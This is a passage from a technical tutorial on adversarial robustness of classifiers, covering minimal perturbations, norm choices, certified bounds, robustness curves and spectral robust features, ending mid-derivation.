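# Building classifiers with adversarially robust features and measuring the smallest perturbation that changes their label

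## Robustness as the distance to the decision boundary

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "legitimate" for a file. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which those labels stay the same under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Neural networks that label ordinary images very accurately often switch to a wrong label after a change too slight for a person to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A natural way to measure robustness is by how far an input has to move before its label changes.

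### Scores, margins and norms

A neural network classifier consists of an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the input, which for an image is a list of pixel values, into another list of numbers called features. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion preserves their order, so it does not change the label.

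The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score. For example, the margin is 3 if the scores are 7, 4 and 1. The scores change as the input changes, and the margin is zero at inputs where the two highest scores are equal. These inputs make up the decision boundary, which divides the space of all possible inputs into regions that each have one label.

A perturbation $r$ lists the change to each input value, and a norm measures its size as a single number. Four norms are in common use. For the perturbation (1, −2, 0, 2), ℓ0 counts the changed values and gives 3, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes and gives 5, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, also 3, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change, 2. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is usually called one.) The choice of norm affects what a small perturbation looks like. According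 to *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), typically minimizing ℓ∞ changes every value slightly, minimizing ℓ1 concentrates the change on a few values or even one, and minimizing ℓ2 spreads the change out but keeps it localized.

### The minimal perturbation

The minimal perturbation at an input $x$ is the smallest $r$ for which the label of $x + r$ differs from the label of $x$. Writing $k(x)$ for the label, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of the classifier at $x$ as the size of that perturbation:

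$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x+r) \neq k(x).$$

They use the ℓ2 norm, but any norm works. Work on images usually also requires $x + r$ to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Two classes tie at the boundary, so a perturbation that lands exactly there may need to be slightly larger to change the label. The distance is the size at which the tie occurs.

The definition does not use the correct label. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that one can therefore estimate the distance on unlabelled data. For the same reason, a classifier can be very robust at an input it gets wrong.

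The minimal perturbation in the ℓ2 norm meets a smooth decision boundary at a right angle, because a slanted path could be shortened. Scaling it down by any factor below one leaves the label unchanged. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses both properties to test whether an algorithm's perturbation could be the smallest.

The search for inputs that evade a classifier began with spam filters, and the early methods covered only linear classifiers and others with a convex region for one class. In 2013 two groups posed this search as a minimization that could also be applied to neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied malware detection in PDF files. Their method followed gradients, so it worked on non-linear support vector machines and neural networks as well as on linear classifiers. They minimized the classifier's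 "malicious" score within a fixed maximum distance from the original file, because a file that only just crosses the boundary is easy to catch by shifting the threshold slightly, so an attacker would want to land well inside the legitimate region.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) minimized the distance itself. They chose a target label and looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced it while keeping the pixels in range. The smallest such perturbation over all wrong labels is the minimal perturbation defined above. If one could solve Biggio and colleagues' problem exactly for every maximum distance, the smallest distance at which the score changed sign would also be the distance to the boundary.

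Szegedy and colleagues' experiments also showed that testing with random noise reveals little about the distance to the decision boundary, because random noise almost never points in the directions where the boundary is close. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they needed an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) to make a small sigmoid network misclassify every training image. Random Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network.

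### The distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula. With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, so we can use a single score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ is the bias. The sign of the score gives the label, and its absolute value is the margin.

Adding $r$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot r$. To reach the boundary, this change has to cancel $f(x)$ completely, so $|w \cdot r| = |f(x)|$. Hölder's inequality limits how much change a perturbation of a given size can buy:

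$$|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_q \, \|r\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

It follows that $r$ cannot be smaller than $|f(x)| / \|w\|_q$. Some perturbation always attains this value, so the distance is

$$\Delta_p(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, and it equals the most that the score can change per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of size one in ℓ∞ can change every input value by one unit at once, so all the weights contribute and the dual is the ℓ1 norm. In ℓ1, the absolute changes to the input values can sum to at most one unit. The score changes most when the whole unit is applied to the input value with the largest weight in absolute value, so the dual is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

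Take weights (3, 4), bias −5 and input (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Minimal perturbation | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

Each of the three points reached has a score of exactly zero. The ℓ0 distance is 1, since changing the second value alone is enough. Limits on the input can make the distance larger. If negative values were not allowed, the point (3, −1) would be out of bounds. The smallest ℓ1 change would then lower the second value to 0 and the first to 5/3, a distance of 16/3, and the ℓ0 distance would rise to 2.

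With more than two classes, each rival class $j$ has its own linear boundary with the predicted class $c$, and the distance is the smallest of the separate distances:

$$\Delta_p(x) = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}.$$

The class with the second highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 points with a weight difference of norm 1, and a third class trails by 5 points with a weight difference of norm 10. The runner-up's boundary is then 2 units away, while the third class's is 0.5 units away.

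Deep networks are not linear, and Szegedy and colleagues noted that computing the distance exactly is hard in general. The formula is still useful because networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are linear within small patches of input space. Etmann and colleagues show that replacing the weights in the formula with the local gradients gives the exact distance if the patch around $x$ reaches as far as the boundary. The patch usually does not reach that far, but the result can still be a decent approximation, and in their experiments it was close to the distances that attacks found.

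### Why a large margin is not a large distance

The margin alone does not measure robustness, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. A classifier whose score for "cat" leads by 10 points may be no more robust than one whose score leads by 1. Doubling the weights and the bias in the example, to (6, 8) and −10, raises the score to 40, but it also doubles the dual norm of the weights from 5 to 10, so the ℓ2 distance is still 4. Ng and Ma (2019) use the same doubling in *CS229 Lecture Notes* to explain why the raw margin is a poor measure of confidence, since rescaling can make it arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

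The problem also occurs in real networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, the margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For a network built to limit how fast its scores can change, the label provably stays the same within a distance of about 0.24 from that image.

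The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input, a rate that the margin alone doesn't give. For a linear score, the constant is the dual norm of the weights, which is why the doubling cancelled out. For a curved function, it is the steepest slope, either over all inputs or, for a local constant, within a stated region. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture the function's graph as lying inside a double cone whose sides have that slope. A known Lipschitz constant therefore turns a margin into a guaranteed distance: a score of 20 that can fall by at most 5 per unit cannot reach zero in under 4 units.

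### From one input to a dataset

Each input has its own distance to the decision boundary, and researchers summarize these distances in several ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the norm of the input and take the mean. Etmann and colleagues report the median, because a few very large values, especially from a weak attack, can distort the mean. Robust accuracy is instead the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose label no perturbation up to a fixed size ε can change.

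These summaries can give different rankings of the same models. For example, two classifiers, A and B, might both label five test inputs correctly. Model A has a distance of 1 at every input, and model B has distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3 and 3.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1 | 1.32 |
| Median distance | 1 | 0.2 |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 | 100% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 2 | 0% | 40% |

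The robustness–perturbation curve avoids having to choose. It plots robust accuracy against the radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it as

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\|\delta^\star(x)\| > \varepsilon\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set, $\delta^\star(x)$ is the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong at $x$, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input that the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero under this definition and never counts. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when the radius is zero and can only fall from there. The area under it is the mean distance, with misclassified inputs entered as zeros.

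Curves that cross, like those of models A and B, also occur among published models. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 published robust models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When they changed the radius from the value used by the RobustBench leaderboard, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. A ranking at one radius is therefore weak evidence about which model is more robust at another.

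### Bounds from above and below

For most networks, researchers know only upper and lower bounds on the true distance. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label. If it finds one of size 0.5, then 0.5 is an upper bound on the smallest such perturbation. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the attack may have been too weak. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the label, and that size is a lower bound. Weng and colleagues note that useful lower bounds are harder to obtain than upper bounds, which any successful attack provides.

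Upper bounds can be very loose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the robustness of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave an average perturbation of 0.047 times the image's length. Their own iterative method gave 0.0019, about 25 times smaller. Relying on the one-step attack alone would have made the network seem far more robust than it was.

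For a whole dataset, the true curve also lies between an upper bound drawn from attacks and a lower bound drawn from certificates. When the two bounds meet at an input, the distance there is known exactly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification to find such exact distances in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, and proved that retraining on adversarial examples had increased the necessary distortion by a factor of 4.2. Proofs of this kind require a great deal of computation as networks grow.

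Robustness and certifiability are separate properties, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each without the other. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be robust, in that it is hard to fool, but not certifiable, because there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is always certifiable by the formula above, but its certified radii will be tiny if its boundary runs close to the data. A small certified radius may therefore reflect either a nearby boundary or a loose proof. An attack that changes the label with a perturbation only slightly larger than the certified radius would show that the boundary is nearby. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If the model labels an image of a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will also label every image within the certified radius as a dog.

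### Robust features and added defences

When a classifier consists of an encoder and a linear head, the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary depends on both the distance in feature space and how much the encoder stretches changes in the input. Because the head is linear, the exact formula gives the distance in feature space. Suppose that distance is 4 units. If the encoder can stretch a small change in the input by a factor of up to 100, the guaranteed distance in input space is only 4/100, or 0.04. If the maximum stretch is 2, the guaranteed distance is 2 units.

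An encoder that gave every input the same features would have low stretch, but the head could not use those features to tell the classes apart. A robust feature must vary across the data, so that it helps distinguish the classes, but change little under small perturbations. When the head relies on such features, the decision boundary lies further from the data.

Many proposed defences add something around the classifier, such as a filter that cleans the input or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, without changing the features it uses. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) distinguish "true" robustness, which requires pushing the boundary away from the data, from a "false" sense of robustness, which comes from blocking one particular attack or hiding the non-robust features from it. Add-on defences have a poor record. Brau and colleagues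 describe a recurring pattern in which a filter or detector works against the attacks known at the time, then fails against stronger or better-tuned ones. Weng and colleagues cite a single attack that got past ten detection methods.

A filter can still increase robustness, because a filter followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, and its decision boundary will be further from the inputs if the filter removes small perturbations. The fair test is to measure the distance for the whole system, with an attack that takes the filter into account. With a detector, rejection is an extra outcome, so the relevant distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that both changes the label and escapes detection.

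## Choosing the norm, the label and the radius

Before building a robust classifier or measuring its robustness, a researcher has to choose a norm, decide what counts as a changed label and, for most tests, pick a radius. The same network can look robust under one set of choices and fragile under another.

### What each norm allows

An ℓ∞ limit lets an adversary change every input value at once, each by at most ε. High dimension helps this adversary because many tiny changes can all push the score the same way, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. An ℓ2 limit lets the adversary concentrate the change on one small region or spread it thinly. An ℓ0 limit fits an adversary who can change a few pixels by any amount but cannot touch the rest.

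For an input with $d$ values, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of a perturbation are related by

$$\|r\|_\infty \le \|r\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_\infty.$$

The left inequality is an equality when only one value changes, and the right one is an equality when every value changes by the same amount. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255, a common radius for such images, can therefore have an ℓ2 norm of up to about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of up to 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.

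A guarantee in one norm implies a weaker guarantee in another. A classifier that keeps its label within an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 also keeps it under every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255. But a guarantee for ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 gives an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031. Attack results need no conversion, because the perturbation can be measured directly in every norm. Each measurement is an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label in that norm.

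The conversion can mislead when the aim is to compare norms. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and has a far larger volume, so it will contain more images that should have a different label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, suggest comparing balls of equal volume instead. In high dimension, that means multiplying the ℓ2 radius by about 0.48, which gives 0.84 here. They were answering Ian Goodfellow, who had favoured ℓ∞ for handwritten digits because an ℓ2 ball of radius 3.96 can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7, while ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.14 seemed to prevent such changes of class. An ℓ∞ ball with the same volume as that ℓ2 ball would have a radius of about 0.3.

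Fawzi and colleagues still thought ℓ∞ was probably the better choice for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They also made a counterexample, a set of pale pictures of sports balls in which any two pictures differ by at most 0.11 at each pixel. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.11 around any picture therefore contains every class, while the ℓ2 ball of equal volume correctly excludes the other pictures. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application.

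Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list other measures of distance, including perceptual metrics and Wasserstein distances. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces pixel changes with a model of natural variation, such as changes in the weather in a photograph of a street sign. These alternatives come closer to what people mean by a small change, but they require a model of perception or of weather, which may be wrong.

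### Valid ranges and rescaled inputs

Security researchers usually exclude images with pixel values below 0 or above 1 because such values would reveal an attack. As the linear example showed, this restriction can increase the distance to the decision boundary. It can never reduce that distance, so a certified radius that ignores the valid range is still correct. An attack that ignores the range may give a distance that no valid image achieves. If the system stores pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, rounding also removes any perturbation that changes each pixel by less than half a step.

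The radius also depends on the scale of the pixel values, so 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1 is the same change as 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Many networks first standardize each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.125, and limiting an attack to 8/255 on the standardized values would allow only a quarter of the intended change. If the channels have different standard deviations, an ℓ2 ball in pixel space becomes an ellipsoid after standardization. The simplest remedy is to treat standardization as the first layer of the classifier and measure every perturbation in the original pixels.

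### The model's own label or the true label

The minimal perturbation is the smallest one that changes the model's label, while the robustness–perturbation curve uses the smallest one that makes the model wrong. Their sizes differ only at inputs the model already mislabels. For these inputs, the curve uses a distance of zero, while the minimal perturbation moves the input to the nearest different label, which may also be wrong.

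Suppose a model labels four of five test images correctly and mislabels the fifth. The smallest distance at which the model's predicted label changes is 1 for each of the four correct images and 3 for the mislabelled one.

| Convention | Distance at the mislabelled image | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the model's own label | 3 | 1.4 |
| Differs from the true label | 0 | 0.8 |
| Leave out mislabelled images | – | 1.0 |

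Under the first convention, which measures the distance to a change in the model's own label, misclassifying an image raises the model's apparent robustness. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite distance everywhere, but on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is 10% at every radius. Leaving out misclassified images creates a subtler problem, because two models with different errors are then measured on different images.

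Tests usually compare the model's predictions with the true label, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) does in its definition of robust accuracy. Certificates guarantee only that the model's own label won't change. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the ground truth while the model is running, and that no current approach is close to doing this.

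Both conventions use the original image's true label and assume it still applies after the perturbation. Whether that holds depends on the radius.

### How far apart the classes are

Researchers often choose a radius based on what people can see. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked images of ballot marks, found that changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible for all the models it tested. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 as its main setting. Raising it to 8/255 slightly lowered the robust models' accuracy on unperturbed test images, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

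The distance between classes sets a firmer limit. If two images with different true labels are a distance $s$ apart, no classifier can be correct and robust at both for a radius of $s/2$ or more, because the point halfway between them would need two labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

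| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three images, of 73,257, that were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger in all four datasets.

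Yang and colleagues then proved that this separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, where a class means every input that could ever carry that label, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input that moves by less than $r$ stays within $r$ of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every other class, so its label does not change. Since the usual radii are well below half the measured distances, they conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets, and that the trade-off seen in practice comes from the training methods.

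That conclusion assumes that the separation measured within each dataset holds for the complete classes used in the proof, although closer pairs may exist outside the dataset. It also assumes that a training algorithm can find the robust classifier, when the proof shows only that one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which one fragile feature gives the label exactly, so a linear classifier learns the task perfectly. Each problem also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but it depends on a rule linking the other features to the label, and there are so many possible rules that the right one is hard to learn from data.

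### A limit that depends on the kind of classifier

Even when the classes are far apart, a simple classifier may be unable to keep its decision boundary far from the inputs. For two-class problems, Fawzi and colleagues derived upper limits on the mean size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the model's own label.

For a linear classifier, the distance at each input is the absolute value of its score divided by $\|w\|_2$. Suppose the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. All scores are then positive in one class and negative in the other, so the mean absolute score is half the difference between the two classes' mean scores. The bias cancels out, and the mean distance is $w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}) / (2\|w\|_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the mean inputs of the two classes. This can't exceed half the distance between those means. With errors allowed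 and a bias of zero, the limit becomes

$$\rho \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}\|_2 + 2MR,$$

where $\rho$ is the mean distance, $R$ is the error rate and $M$ is the largest length an input can have. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the means a measure of distinguishability. If it is small, every accurate linear classifier is fragile, however it was trained.

The limit for quadratic classifiers of the form $x^\top A x$ uses a different measure. Let $C_1$ and $C_{-1}$ be the matrices of average products of pairs of input values in each class, and $p_1$ and $p_{-1}$ the shares of the two classes. For a classifier without errors,

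$$\rho \le 2\sqrt{K\,\|p_1 C_1 - p_{-1} C_{-1}\|_*}.$$

The norm here is the sum of the matrix's singular values. $K$ limits how much the most positive and most negative eigenvalues of $A$ can differ in magnitude. Errors add a term that grows with the error rate.

A toy problem shows why the two limits can be far apart. Each 2×2 image contains a vertical or a horizontal line, and the vertical images are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, but a faint change in brightness changes the label (the ℓ2 length of this change is 0.1 in one version of the problem). A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so changing its label requires altering the line itself, and the minimal perturbation has length 0.71.

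Fawzi and colleagues also compared the limits with support vector machines trained on two real tasks. They scaled every image to length 1, so their distances can't be compared with pixel-scale figures such as 1.74.

| Quantity (ℓ2) | Digits 4 and 5 | CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Limit for linear classifiers without errors | 0.14 | 0.06 |
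| Measured, linear | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Limit for quadratic classifiers without errors | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Measured, quadratic | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The linear limit is informative because it is far below the distance between the classes. The quadratic limit adds no information because it is larger than the mean distance to the nearest image of the other class, which already caps the mean robustness of any error-free classifier. Fawzi and colleagues took the results as a sign that more flexible classifiers can be more robust. The results on the digits fit that reading, but on the CIFAR-10 task the quadratic classifier was no more robust than the linear one. Fawzi and colleagues left a comparable limit for deep networks to future work.

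### When the true class changes inside the radius

The main objection to measuring robustness within a norm ball is that a perturbation inside the ball can change what the image shows. A classifier that keeps its original label is then wrong, but the usual test counts it as robust.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how insensitive a classifier can be to changes in an image. They built a network that can also run in reverse, from internal values to an image, and combined the class scores of one ImageNet photograph with the remaining internal values of another. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. They did not limit the size of the change, so the experiment does not show whether this also happens within the usual radii.

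A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), considers bounded changes. One example is an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The rounding removes most small ℓ∞ changes, so the classifier is very robust by the usual test. But a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can round to the same image.

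In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argue that no radius works if the norm doesn't match human judgement. In one of their examples, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. If the radius is small enough to exclude the pineapple, the classifier can still fail on harmless changes just outside it, but a radius large enough to cover those changes requires the classifier to label the pineapple a goldfinch. They also prove that building a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would be a perfect classifier.

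To test the objection, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST test digits and searched for the closest training image of a different class to each one, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered each digit to bring it closer to its match, within a fixed limit. One author also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

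| Alteration | Share given a new label by people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic (26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

On the images at radius 0.3 whose label people had changed, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time. A network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 never agreed with it. Another model, with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4, matched the original label on 96% of the 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, but matched people's labels on only 63%. The proof was correct, but many of the labels it guaranteed were no longer right. On the hand-edited digits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time.

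These results also weaken the case for basing a safe radius on the distance between natural images of different classes. Half the class separation on MNIST is 0.369, but people gave a different label to about a fifth of the digits perturbed by 0.3. On CIFAR-10, half the separation is about 27/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. Even if two natural images are far apart, an artificial image much closer to one of them may belong to another class.

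The objection is strongest at large radii. It is easiest to show on MNIST, the only dataset that had models robust to such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues also found some harm from training at smaller radii. A model trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on examples altered by 0.3 or more. This doesn't contradict the model's intended guarantee, because those examples lie outside its training radius.

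A robust model can keep the same label after a perturbation that changes which digit people see. "Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" traces this problem to features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but it doesn't define an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the models agree with people more often, but models trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

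Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the trade-off and then reduced it. Adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss, cut their network's accuracy on the hand-edited digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. They also had ten people label 500 of the automatically generated examples and found that the algorithm's labels were often unreliable. Training on both kinds of adversarial example, with the human labels, gave 79.0% accuracy under ordinary attacks and 71.0% on the hand-edited digits. The best networks trained for only one of these goals reached 88.9% and 80.0% respectively.

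In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) report that changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are imperceptible, that changes of 16/255 alter what some images seem to show, and that changes of 32/255 often change the class a person would give. Raising the radius of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to conflicting training examples, such as a frog altered to look partly like a deer but still labelled "frog". Their method keeps the same norm but requires a stable label only where the image still looks the same, and lets the prediction change where the image starts to resemble another class.

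### Tables and text

Using a pixel norm assumes that all input values share a scale and can vary continuously, which is rarely true of a table. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a German credit dataset in which an attack changes the prediction from "no default" to "default" by raising the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, lengthening it from 24 to 31.3 months and lowering the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. In raw units, the ℓ2 length of this perturbation is about 2,222 and comes almost entirely from the loan amount. If the amount were in thousands of marks, the change in months would contribute the most.

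He and colleagues therefore report four measures: the ℓ2 length, the number of features changed, whether the altered record is a statistical outlier, and the total change with each numerical feature divided by its standard deviation,

$$\sum_j \frac{|\tilde{x}_j - x_j|}{\sigma_j}.$$

Categories such as "rents" or "owns" need a separate rule that allows only valid substitutions. If each category has its own column of zeros and ones, replacing one category with another changes two entries and has an ℓ2 length of about 1.41, however similar the two categories are. In tests on eleven datasets, ℓ∞ attacks succeeded more often than ℓ2 attacks but produced less realistic records.

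None of the four measures accounts for how hard it is for a person to change each feature. An applicant can ask for a smaller loan but can't lower their age. A weighted ℓ1 norm, $\sum_j c_j |r_j|$, can reflect this by giving each feature a penalty $c_j$ per unit of change and fixing the features that nobody can change. The penalties can alter which perturbation is smallest. In the earlier linear example, with weights (3, 4) and a score of 20, the smallest ℓ1 change lowers the second value by 5. If the second value has twice the penalty of the first, the smallest weighted change lowers the first value by 20/3 instead.

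For text, edit distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions, of characters or words, that turn one text into another. It is always a whole number. Comparing texts position by position doesn't work, because one letter inserted at the start shifts everything after it. Robustness certificates in edit distance exist for some text classifiers. However, texts a small edit distance apart can differ in meaning. Adding "not" to "the film was good" is a single word edit, but it should change a sentiment classifier's label.

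## Constructing robust features from the geometry of the data

Once a norm and a radius ε are chosen, the next task is to find robust features. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) treat this as a separate problem, simpler than training a robust classifier. They look for a function of the input that changes little when the input moves by up to ε but still varies across the data. They make the second condition exact by requiring the feature's squared deviations from its mean to sum to one over the whole dataset.

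Neither requirement involves the labels, so a feature can meet both and still not help tell a cat from a dog. Its usefulness for classification needs a separate test.

### From stable features to a stable label

The head is linear, so the exact distance formula for linear classifiers also applies to the features. If $w_j$ is the head's weight vector for class $j$ and $f_j(x)$ is that class's score, a perturbation that displaces the features by $d$ cannot change the predicted class $c$ as long as, for every rival $j$,

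$$\|d\|_2 < \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_2}.$$

With two classes, a margin of 0.2 and a weight difference of norm 0.5, the head's label stays the same if the features move by less than 0.4. A larger displacement does not always change the label, because the adversary controls only the input and may be unable to move the features in the worst direction.

### Spectral features

Garg and colleagues build their features from the distances between data points:

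1. Choose a threshold $T$ and join every two data points that are at most $T$ apart.
2. Write the resulting graph as a matrix $L$, its Laplacian. The diagonal entry for each point is its number of neighbours. The entry for a pair of points is −1 if the graph joins them and 0 if it does not.
3. Find the eigenvector of $L$ with the second smallest eigenvalue, scaled to length one.
4. Use each point's entry in that eigenvector as its feature value.

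The reason for using the Laplacian is that, for any assignment $v$ of values to the points,

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{joined pairs}} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

The first eigenvector gives every point the same value, which makes this sum zero. The second eigenvector minimizes the sum among assignments whose values average zero and have squares that sum to one, so it gives neighbouring points values as similar as the required spread allows. Later eigenvectors provide further features.

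To compute the feature for a new input, Garg and colleagues add the input to the training set, rebuild the graph and use the input's entry in the new eigenvector. Reversing every sign in an eigenvector gives another valid eigenvector, so they pick the version that agrees better with the original one. This method takes a lot of computation because every prediction needs a new eigenvector calculation over the whole training set.

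### How far spectral features can move

If every data point moves by up to ε, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε. The new graph then keeps every edge that exists at threshold $T - 2\varepsilon$ and gains none that is missing at $T + 2\varepsilon$. Let $\lambda_k^-$ and $\lambda_k^+$ be the $k$th smallest Laplacian eigenvalues at these two thresholds, and let $v$ and $v'$ be the feature values of the whole dataset before and after the change. Garg and colleagues prove that

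$$\min_{s = \pm 1} \|v - s v'\|_2^2 \le 8 \cdot \frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}.$$

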